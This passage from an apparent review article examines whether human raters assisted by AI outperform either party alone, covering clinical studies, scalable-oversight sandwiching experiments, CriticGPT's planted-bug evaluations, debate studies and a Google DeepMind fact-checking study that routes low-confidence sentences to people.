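A simpler explanation is that Human Correction gets harder to satisfy as the AI improves, even if people behave as before. In the MRI study, the AI was right in 284 of the disagreements and the radiologists in 223. If the radiologists had kept their own answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, they would have failed, because they would have kept more wrong answers than right ones. To pass, they had to keep right answers at a rate at least 1.27 times the rate for wrong ones (284 divided by 223), or slightly more to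 make up for the ten lost elsewhere. The actual ratio was 1.08, so they were barely able to tell which of their own answers were wrong.

There are several reasons not to generalise from three passes in seven. Five of the studies used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers chose in advance. In the ECG study, for instance, they set its accuracy at 70% and made it right on all of the first five cases. A real model might get different cases wrong, and the overlap between human and AI errors affects how much a team can gain. Both teams that used a real AI passed, but one of those studies used only 12 X-ray images.

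The studies also overlap. Three of the endoscopy data sets come from one project with 274 medical professionals, and the MRI and ECG data come from another. Some of the margins are narrow. For example, the team judging small-bowel lesions gave 21 fewer right answers than the AI in 4,480 decisions. Campagner and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis was not a controlled test of the theory. Nobody varied the AI's accuracy while holding the clinicians and the cases constant, so the data can't show that a stronger AI caused the failures.

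### What each party already knows

The patterns also show how much of the possible improvement a team achieved. Hemmer and colleagues call this possible improvement complementarity potential and divide it into two parts. Inherent potential covers the better party's errors on items that the other party gets right alone, and collaborative potential covers the items that both get wrong. In their example of 25 items, the AI is the better party and makes 13 errors, eight on items that the human gets right and five on items that both get wrong.

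The realised effect is divided in the same way. In the example, the team adopts the human's right answer on three items, so the inherent effect is three. It also solves three items that neither party could solve alone but gets two wrong that the AI had right, so the collaborative effect is one. The total gain is four.

Applied to the MRI counts, this division shows where the deficit came from. The AI made 306 errors. The radiologists' first answers were right in 223 of these cases, and they kept 202 of them, so they used almost all of the inherent potential. In the other 83 cases their first answers were also wrong, and they found the right answer once. They also rejected or abandoned 249 of the AI's right answers, which outweighed these gains. The inherent effect is therefore 202 and the collaborative effect is minus 248, which together give the deficit of 46.

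Inherent potential exists because the human and the AI have different information or different abilities. Hemmer and colleagues tested the effect of information in an experiment on estimating house prices. Their model estimated each price from the street, the city, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants saw only these details and the model's estimate, while others also saw a photograph of the house. The model's average error on the 15 houses in the experiment was $163,080. The photograph increased both the inherent potential and the part of it that teams realised, and it led to complementarity. An annotator who can open a source that the AI rater has not read may have a similar advantage, but one who reads the same text as the AI has to rely on judging it differently.

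### Limits from shared errors

Error correlation is the usual measure of how much a person's mistakes overlap with an AI's. It is 0 when their mistakes are independent and 1 when both err on exactly the same items. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, argue that complementarity is impossible above a certain error correlation.

In their model, the person and the AI answer yes-or-no questions. Each receives a signal about the right answer, with noise that follows a bell curve, and reports an answer and a confidence level. A fixed rule then combines these into a team answer. When errors are highly correlated, most disagreements occur on items where both the person and the AI are close to guessing, so their confidence levels barely help to show which is right. Above the threshold, no rule of this kind is more accurate than the better of the two alone.

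Guo and colleagues' numerical threshold is not safe to use, because their formula is valid only for accuracies near 50%, as a footnote acknowledges. They say that two parties who are each 80% accurate can achieve complementarity only if their error correlation is below 0.8. At that accuracy, the formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which rules nothing out because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The theorem also does not cover teams that reach new answers by discussing the evidence, as when an annotator reads a model's argument and then checks a source.

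The general idea has some empirical support. Guo and colleagues analysed 4,000 pairings of people with image classifiers and used a computer to combine their separate answers. Pairs below the estimated threshold gained 4.2% on average, and pairs above it gained 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

When people combine the answers themselves, low error correlation does not guarantee success. Different errors give a team the opportunity to improve, but someone still has to recognise which answer is wrong. The counts in the clinical studies imply an error correlation of only 0.04 for knee MRI, where the team failed, and 0.36 for colorectal lesions, where it passed. Across all seven studies, the correlations range from 0.04 to 0.37 among the failures and from 0.01 to 0.36 among the successes.

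Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, proves that complementarity is impossible if the final answer is always either the person's own or the AI's, however well the person chooses. This is because Ferrario sets a higher standard than the ordinary test, under which the team's average performance has to beat the average from taking the better of the two answers on every item. Someone who always picked the right answer when one was available would only equal that standard, but they would pass the ordinary test as long as they and the AI were each sometimes right where the other was wrong. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect annotators who accept or reject suggestions to fail the ordinary test.

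### Whether the order of answers matters

A labelling team that collects an answer before showing the AI's suggestion gets an unaided and an assisted label from the same person for every item. These two labels, the AI's label and a reference label are enough to fill in all eight patterns in a trial. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) gives another reason to record the person's answer first, which is that researchers can then work out how well an optimal combination of the person's and the AI's answers would have done.

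When annotators see the suggestion from the start, the first digit of the code is missing. If the AI is right and the annotator agrees, the pattern could be 111 or 011, and nobody can tell whether the suggestion helped the annotator. A separate group of unaided annotators can provide an average for comparison, but not the pattern for each item.

Whether readers answer before or after seeing the AI's diagnosis can also change the result. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) tested both orders in the experiments behind the MRI and ECG data, which they describe in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*. In the ECG experiment, they randomly divided 44 readers into two groups. Working alone, novices were 45% accurate, experts 66% and the AI 70%. Readers who answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis reached a final accuracy of 63% to 69%, depending on their experience and on whether they also saw an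 explanation. Those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 82% to 83%. The teams therefore passed the complementarity test only when readers saw the AI's diagnosis first, by at least 12 percentage points.

In the MRI experiment, each radiologist used one order for half of the scans and the other order for the rest. Accuracy was 81% to 86% with the AI's answer first and 73% to 85% with the radiologist's answer first. The low end of the second range comes from cases in which radiologists also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Without the heat map, those who answered first scored 84% to 85%, which was better than the AI. (The 77% in the 2026 analysis is lower than these figures would lead one to expect, so the two papers may not have counted the same decisions.)

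Cabitza and colleagues had not expected that showing the AI's answer first would work better. They suggest that people anchor on their own diagnosis once they have committed to it. This would fit the 440 of 507 disagreements in which radiologists kept their original answer. It remains a conjecture, because the experiments did not measure anchoring separately.

Other studies suggest the opposite. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), participants examined medical images of animals with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. Seeing the AI's findings first increased anchoring but improved their diagnoses only marginally, because they also followed its wrong advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reviews earlier work and reports that people decide faster and feel more confident when the AI answers first. Answering before the AI makes them less likely to accept its mistakes, but also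 makes experts less likely to use advice that is better than their own judgment. One of the studies in the review found no difference in accuracy between the two orders.

A trial in which people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may therefore be a poor guide to a labelling tool that shows its suggestion immediately. People in the trial will probably stick to their own answers more, and to the AI's less, than they would when using the tool. Which of these differences matters more will depend on the job. Annotators who know that a suggestion is coming might also put less effort into their first label, which would make unaided labelling look worse than it is. The clinicians were mostly specialists or trainees judging cases in their own field, so crowd workers on an unfamiliar task could respond differently, whether they see the suggestion before or after answering.

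Another arrangement avoids the question of order by not showing anyone the AI's answer. One person judges the case, and if the AI disagrees, a second person judges it too, and the majority decides. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), call this displacement. It was the most accurate arrangement for MRI scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%), while showing the AI's answer first was best only for ECGs (82%). If people are right with probability $H$ and the AI with probability $A$, and all their errors are independent, the expected accuracy is

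$$HA+(1-H)AH+H(1-A)H$$

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it, and where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. With $H$ and $A$ both at 80%, the formula gives an accuracy of about 90%. The second person would label 32 of every 100 items, so the method would take 132 human judgments, compared with 200 if every annotator labelled each item before and after seeing a suggestion. The formula overestimates accuracy for labelling, though, because different annotators are likely to mislabel the same sentences.

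## Early tests of chat and critique assistance for human raters

In the experiments described so far, the AI gave people an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and they accepted or rejected it. A language model can also discuss a question with an annotator, or critique the work the annotator is judging. Anthropic tested discussion in 2022, and OpenAI tested critiques in 2024. The human-AI teams in Anthropic's test achieved complementarity. Whether the teams in OpenAI's test did depends on how heavily one weighs false alarms against real errors found.

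### Supervising a model that knows more than its users

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, wanted to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem known as scalable oversight. Researchers can't tell whether the supervision worked if nobody can do the task better than the AI, so they used a design called sandwiching, which Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without the experts' help, and the experts judge the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and clinicians then check it.

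This design is useful for labelling because the experts who supply the reference labels take no part in the assisted work. The model's suggestions therefore cannot influence the labels used to judge correctness.

The experiment used a simpler version that replaced the experts with the answer keys of two existing datasets. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, up to professional level. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. A story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find what they needed.

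The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task. They answered 100 questions while chatting with an Anthropic model and then a different 100 without it. They saw the correct answer after each question.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
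| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (MMLU) or readers with no time limit (QuALITY), published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model alone did best when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that a second model scored highest. Both teams still beat this method by about ten percentage points. With 100 questions, the standard error of a team's score is at most about four points, so luck is unlikely to explain both results.

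The human figures leave out two participants, one who scored 84% on MMLU without help and one who scored 89% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues excluded them because the design requires people who know less than the model. Including them would raise the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY, still below the model's best scores. But the exclusions also removed the two people the model was least likely to help.

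On MMLU, the model raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, but their accuracy only from 57% to 75%. The researchers also combined the four participants' answers, weighted by confidence. The combined answers with the maximum confidence of 99% were right only 81% of the time, so a developer who kept only the most confident labels would still have kept many wrong ones.

### Whether people checked the model or deferred to it

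Participants said they questioned the model carefully by asking for individual facts before asking for an answer, restarting the conversation to check for contradictions, and posing each option as a separate true-or-false question. These habits may not explain the gain. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that longer conversations about MMLU questions were associated with worse results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

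Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may simply have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. A rough calculation shows that this could be enough. Suppose people know the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guess among four options on the others. Their unaided score of 57.2% then implies

$$k+\frac{1-k}{4}=0.572,\qquad k\approx 0.43$$

If they accept the model's direct answer on the remaining 57% of questions, and it is right on 57.2% of those, their accuracy is

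$$0.43+0.57\times 0.572\approx 0.76$$

The actual figure was 75.4%, so people could have reached it without catching any mistakes in the model's reasoning. The calculation relies on the generous assumption that the model does as well on questions people can't answer as on those they can. Conversation length doesn't show whether people caught mistakes either, since they probably talk longer about harder questions.

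The explanation does not fit QuALITY, where Recchia and colleagues found no link between length and accuracy. Participants often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story, so they could check an answer without reading all 5,000 words.

If the MMLU gain did come from people knowing things that the model didn't, it should disappear on questions where they have little knowledge to add. Recchia and colleagues tested 192 people on such questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions, discussed them with a model and answered again. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three.

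People were 55% accurate before the conversation and 71% accurate afterwards. The model alone was 75% accurate, so they would have done better by always accepting its direct answer. Their final answers were right in 72 of the 192 conversations where the direct answer was wrong, and wrong in about 103 of the 576 where it was right. Twenty of the 72 weren't corrections by the participant, because the model's arguments in those conversations favoured the right answer.

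Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This made them more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong. They scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

A second study gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. They scored 74%, or 73% when they also had AI-written suggestions for what to look up. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong.

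Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Their scores were much more spread out, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 to 6 in the assisted groups. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, scored higher than all 106 assisted participants. Ten people are too few to show that GPT-4's answers held the best researchers back, but the narrow spread in the assisted groups is what one would expect if most people were following the same source.

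### Planted bugs as reference labels

Multiple-choice questions have an answer key, but nobody can be sure of having found every fault in a computer program. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) solved part of this problem by adding their own faults to programs.

They studied CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to criticise answers containing Python code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code. They were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, so that the test would not be too easy.

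The description then served as the reference label. Contractors, including the one who had planted the bug, read critiques of the altered program without being told who had written them, and rated whether each one mentioned the bug. This question is narrower than asking how good a review is, and raters agreed on it more often than on a critique's other qualities. The reference label exists before any reviewer has seen the code, so a critic's suggestions cannot change it.

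But the answer key covers only the planted bugs. A reviewer gets no credit for finding a genuine bug that nobody planted, and the key doesn't show whether any other complaint is justified. Planted bugs may also differ from the mistakes models really make, so McAleese and colleagues used a second set of bugs that contractors had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers. These were less severe and easier for people to find. The choice of set matters when comparing humans with AI, because the planted set favours bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed, while the second set contains only bugs that a human had caught.

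Researchers now use planted errors to test AI reviewers of scientific papers, and some of their methods would improve a test of annotators. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses one clean copy of each paper and three with planted errors, and measures false alarms by the complaints about the clean copy. In *Tampered ML* (2026), human reviewers compared the original design of an experiment with an altered one and chose the sounder. They then learned what the planted flaw was and judged whether it was real and consequential. *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses planted errors to measure how many mistakes an AI checker finds, and people separately verify the problems it reports in published papers.

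A catch rate is hard to interpret without some measure of false alarms. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by flagging nearly everything. The results also depended on the kind of error planted. The seven errors that no system caught were all places where Litvak had deleted information.

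### Bugs caught against false alarms

The human reviewers in the CriticGPT study came from the pool of contractors who produced training data for ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes to write a critique. Some worked alone, while others started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could keep, delete, edit or add to them. They often kept or deleted comments but seldom added their own.

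CriticGPT alone caught far more planted bugs than unaided contractors did. McAleese and colleagues compared all three arrangements on bugs that contractors had noticed earlier. They counted a critique as comprehensive if it covered every clear and severe problem. A nitpick is a complaint too minor to matter.

| Reviewer | Comprehensiveness | Invented bugs and nitpicks |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Lowest | Fewest |
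| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | No higher than CriticGPT alone | Between the two |

Jain and colleagues say that CriticGPT could not help the team exceed the AI's own performance, which seems to conflict with McAleese and colleagues' statement that teams moved beyond the "model-only" frontier. Jain and colleagues are right about the number of bugs found, where the team only matched CriticGPT, and about overall preference. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided contractors 63% of the time and preferred the team's critiques to the contractors' 60% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error.

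The frontier takes false alarms into account as well. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT write longer or shorter critiques by generating many candidates and choosing the one with the highest value of

$$\text{predicted quality}+m\times\text{number of passages criticised}$$

Raising $m$ produces longer critiques, which mention more real bugs and also more false ones. Trying several values of $m$ traces out a curve, the frontier, which gives the highest comprehensiveness $C_{\text{AI}}(f)$ that the model can reach with a false-alarm rate of $f$. A team is beyond the frontier if

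$$C_{\text{team}}>C_{\text{AI}}(f_{\text{team}})$$

In other words, the team finds more than the AI would at the same rate of false alarms. The contractors with CriticGPT met this condition, apparently mainly by deleting bad comments.

An invented example shows how the two measures can give different results. Twenty programs each contain one known bug. The first reviewer is an AI critic working alone, and the second is a person who edits that critic's comments. The table also gives results for the critic when it is set to write shorter critiques and for the person working without the critic.

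| Reviewer | Bugs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI critic, long critiques | 16 | 12 |
| Person editing the long critiques | 15 | 5 |
| AI critic, short critiques | 13 | 5 |
| Person alone | 8 | 2 |

If only caught bugs count, the AI critic scores 16 and the team scores 15, so the team fails the complementarity test. If each false alarm does as much harm as missing $w$ bugs, the critic scores $16-12w$ and the team scores $15-5w$, so the team does better whenever $w$ exceeds 1/7.

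This does not yet show that the person is useful, because the developer could also reduce false alarms by shortening the critiques. In the example, the short critiques catch only 13 bugs with the same five false alarms, so the team is beyond the frontier. If the short critiques had caught 15 bugs with four false alarms, using them would have been better than hiring a reviewer.

The team must also beat the person working alone, who scores $8-2w$, and it does when $w$ is below 7/3, or about 2.3. The team is therefore the best of the four options when $w$ is between 1/7 and 7/3. Below that range the AI critic alone scores best, and above it the person alone does.

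Nobody knows the right $w$ for training data. McAleese and colleagues say that finding the best balance would be too expensive because it would require collecting data and training a model separately for each value of $w$.

### From better critiques to better labels

A more complete list of faults may not help annotators choose correctly between two answers. McAleese and colleagues tested this directly with difficult programming problems. Contractors saw two solutions, one that had passed a set of automatic tests and one that had failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was which without running the code. Critiques of both solutions, written by an early version of the critic, did not significantly improve their choices.

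This part of the study is the closest to preference labelling, and its reference labels don't depend on human opinion. The negative result may reflect how the researchers found the solutions. The problems were so hard that ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve them, while the critic had only one attempt to find the errors. A better critic might help, but the result is a reason not to treat more comprehensive critiques as proof of better labels.

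Another result looks more favourable. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second contractors checked flawless-rated answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

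CriticGPT probably found errors that the first contractors had missed. But the 24% comes only from answers in which it had reported a problem, and the people who confirmed those problems had just read its argument, so some may have been persuaded by a false alarm. Planted bugs and automatic tests avoid this difficulty because the correct answers are fixed in advance.

### Debate and other ways of showing alternatives

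A critique presents only the case against an answer, whereas in a debate two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate. With a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model and also tested AI judges on their own. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy stayed roughly the same, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

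The five commercial models that Carro and colleagues tested as judges were 85% to 93% accurate before reading any debate, so they had much less to gain from one than people did. People who read a debate were still 27 points less accurate than the worst of these models, although the title could suggest that people are better judges than weaker AI models. Part of the gap arose because the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the subject. Even so, the result is evidence of augmentation, and complementarity still looks far off.

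The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look more useful than it might be for labelling. Carro and colleagues had the adviser argue for the wrong answer as often as the right one, so anyone who always trusted it would have been right half the time. A labelling assistant gives the answer that it rates as most likely, and is usually right much more often than that. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test, as of 2025, in which human judges using debate or a similar method had outperformed people advised by a current leading model that was free to choose its own side. (Jain and colleagues later included debate among the kinds of assistance in their fact-checking study.)

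Showing people alternatives doesn't necessarily help them notice the AI's mistakes. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items and combined three people's answers to each item by vote. In one condition, raters saw up to three possible answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with a short reason for each. Sonnet alone was 65.3% accurate. The raters were 62.5% accurate without help and 61.7% with it.

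Accuracy changed little overall, but on items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, while on items Sonnet got right, it rose by about seven points. The comparison was observational, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. But raters clearly had trouble using the alternatives. In a dataset about deception by AI systems, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another answer on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they cannot have been deferring to its ranking. Shi and colleagues gave raters only short reasons, whereas the participants who benefited from opposing arguments in Recchia and colleagues' first study could also question the model, and typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

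## Fact-checking ratings at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues tested AI assistance on a real labelling job, in which people judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. They also measured how well an AI rater did the job alone, so their results allow the full complementarity test of whether people and AI together do better than either alone. The combination passed this test when the AI labelled the sentences it was confident about and people labelled the rest. Showing people the AI's work added a smaller gain, which was no longer measurable by the last round of the study.

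### The sentences and the reference labels

The test set contains 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw each sentence with the user's question and the whole answer, because many sentences make no sense alone. In an example from the paper, an answer about green lakes contains the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." A rater has to read the text before it to learn that the elements are phosphorus and nitrogen.

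Three people trained in fact-checking judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view became the reference label. The researchers dropped any sentence that any of the three thought contained nothing to check. They reviewed some of the remaining labels and judged them very accurate.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on worked examples of fact-checking. The examples and the reference labels came from separate pools of people, so the model did not learn to imitate the people who supplied the labels. The AI rater split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web for each one, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. A sentence counted as accurate only if all its claims were accurate.

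The researchers ran the model 50 times on every sentence and discarded any output in the wrong format, which left an average of about 33 outputs per sentence. The more common verdict became the AI's label, and the share of outputs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs called a sentence inaccurate, the label would be "Inaccurate" with 61% confidence. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence could not fall below 50%. The confidence scores matched the AI's actual accuracy fairly well.

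### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

For the first round, Jain and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. They screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. Participants could search the web but saw nothing from the AI, and each sentence received about five ratings. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, while the AI was right 87.7% of the time. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority votes, which is still below the AI.)

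The researchers then kept the AI's label wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the majority vote for the other 280 sentences. This raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%, significantly higher than the AI's. The gain depends only on how many sentences go to people and how much better people are on them. People were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences and the AI on 60.5%, so

$$\text{gain}=\frac{280}{1918}\times(0.713-0.605)\approx 0.016$$

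That is 1.6 percentage points, or about 30 more sentences labelled correctly.

People were also less accurate on the 280 uncertain sentences, but their accuracy fell by only 11 points, compared with 32 for the AI. The totals imply that on the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%.

Routing on confidence doesn't catch errors that the AI makes confidently. The AI mislabelled about 236 sentences, and roughly 125 of these were not sent to people. A higher threshold would send more of them, along with many sentences that the AI labelled correctly. Routing stopped beating the AI alone at a threshold of about 74%.

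Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold by looking at results on the same 1,918 sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated, although a range of thresholds gave an improvement. But a developer has to choose a threshold before seeing the answers. When Shi and colleagues fitted routing rules on separate items from other tasks, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people and the AI.

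The answer key may also favour people slightly. Human fact-checkers wrote it, and they may make some of the same mistakes as other people using a search engine. Raters would then get credit for sharing those mistakes, most likely on the difficult sentences that routing sends to them. Since the whole gain is 30 sentences, a few such errors would noticeably change its size.

### Nine ways of showing the AI's work

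In the second round, the researchers tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. One group worked unaided, and nine groups each saw a different selection from the AI's output. The groups rated the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. The main comparisons use the same 280 sentences as before.

The AI's output had five parts, which the paper illustrates with a sentence about strawberries as a source of vitamin C.

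| Part of the output | Strawberry example |
|---|---|
| Search results | The AI's search queries, with a snippet from each page found |
| Evidence | Quotations stating that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day and that 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg |
| Reasoning | An explanation that strawberries are therefore a good source |
| Verdict | Accurate |
| Confidence | High (95%) |

One group saw only the search results, and another saw the search results and the evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of reasoning, verdict and confidence, and the evidence always accompanied the reasoning. The last group saw a debate between two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. All nine groups saw on-screen warnings that the AI's output could be misleading.

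Only the search results with evidence made raters significantly more accurate. Individual ratings were right 73.3% of the time with this help and 67.3% without it. (A figure caption gives the unaided score as 69.3%, but 67.3% appears elsewhere in the paper and fits the breakdown below.) The AI was right on about 60% of these sentences, so assistance passed the complementarity test on this part of the data, because raters with evidence beat both the AI and unaided raters.

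The result is less secure than its p-value of 0.023 suggests, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group, which made it more likely that at least one would appear to work by chance. The p-value means that a difference this large would be fairly unlikely if the evidence had no effect, but the Bonferroni correction, a standard adjustment for multiple comparisons, would require a p-value below about 0.006. Evidence also did significantly better than only two of the other kinds of help, the debate and the verdict with confidence, so it may not be better than the rest.

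Search results alone made little difference, with a score of 68.7%. Unaided raters could already search the web, so the results added little they couldn't have found themselves. With the evidence, they no longer had to pick out the relevant passages.

Debate did slightly worse than no help, at 64.9%, though the difference was not significant. Raters who saw the debate were no less accurate than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, but no more accurate when it was right, so many may have ignored the debate. It was twice as long as the next longest kind of help, and Jain and colleagues had not trained the model to argue both sides, so this was a weak test of what debate could do for labelling.

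### Why the verdict helped and hurt

The groups differed more when Jain and colleagues separated the sentences that the AI had labelled correctly from those it had not.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

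(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy.)

Compared with unaided raters, those who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict scored about 15 points higher when the AI was right and about 16 points lower when it was wrong. Raters who saw the evidence without a verdict scored eight points higher than unaided raters when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they scored 2.5 points higher, though this difference could easily be chance.

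The effect of assistance on overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI is right. If its accuracy on the sentences is $p$, the change in raters' accuracy is

$$\Delta=p\,g_{\text{right}}+(1-p)\,g_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{wrong}}$ are the changes on the sentences that the AI labels correctly and incorrectly. For reasoning with a verdict, the two almost cancel out when $p$ is about 0.6, which leaves a gain of roughly two points. If both effects stayed the same on easier sentences, showing the reasoning and verdict would become better than showing only the evidence once the AI was right about 74% of the time.

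Routing makes the AI's verdict look especially unhelpful, because it sends people the sentences on which the AI is least reliable. Jain and colleagues found that some other kinds of help worked better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. Varying the help with the AI's confidence did not raise overall accuracy, though, probably because the AI alone was more accurate on those sentences than people with any kind of help.

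The study provides only weak evidence about which part of the AI's output caused the over-reliance. Jain and colleagues found significant over-reliance when the verdict appeared with the reasoning or the confidence score, but not when it appeared alone. They conclude that raters over-rely on a verdict when something else accompanies it. But on the log-odds scale they used, the smallest significant fall in accuracy (0.356) was only slightly larger than the largest non-significant fall (0.343), so a developer cannot assume that a verdict shown alone is safe.

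Paying raters for accuracy did not solve the problem. In a further experiment, raters earned a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% of them right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters were right 67.1% of the time with this incentive, compared with 61.4% without it. But even with the bonus, raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters. Among raters who could earn the bonus, overall accuracy was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Evidence may therefore be less useful to people who are already trying hard.

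### The same pattern in an earlier experiment

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a similar trade-off with an older model. They asked 80 crowd workers, 16 in each of five groups, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claim. The other four also saw either ten passages from Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict, ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, or both the passages and the explanation.

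| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People's overall accuracy was 59% unaided, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Both kinds of help improved accuracy, but neither achieved complementarity, because ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time. Anyone who looked only at the overall scores would have preferred the explanation, since people needed one minute per claim with it and two and a half with the passages.

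Raw passages helped more in this experiment than search results did in the DeepMind study, probably because the unaided group here saw only the claim. In both experiments, the AI's verdict helped most when it was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, and adding the source material did not remove the harm.

In the DeepMind study, all nine kinds of help made raters slower, and evidence slowed them more than several of the others did. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have been following the links more often. A team with a fixed budget would therefore have to weigh evidence against other uses of raters' time, such as collecting more unaided ratings per sentence.

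### Testing the 91.3% result

The paper's best result came from combining routing with evidence. Jain and colleagues ran the evidence condition again to collect enough ratings for a majority vote, about 6.4 per sentence. On the 280 uncertain sentences, individual ratings were 75.1% accurate and majority votes 84.5%. Replacing the AI's labels on these sentences with the majority votes raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, 3.6 points above the AI alone.

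The paper compares this with the 89.3% from routing to unaided raters and finds a significant difference. But the unaided score comes from the first round, and the rounds differed in more than whether raters saw evidence. The researchers opened the later experiment to everyone who had taken part before, so many raters may have had practice. They also collected more ratings per sentence.

The number of ratings matters because a majority vote can correct individual mistakes. If three people are each right with probability $q$ and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

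$$q^3+3q^2(1-q)$$

For $q=0.751$ this gives 84.5%, the score that the majority votes reached with more than six ratings per sentence. Real raters needed more votes because they tend to make mistakes on the same sentences. Voting still added nine points to the accuracy of individual ratings, more than the six points that evidence had added in the second round.

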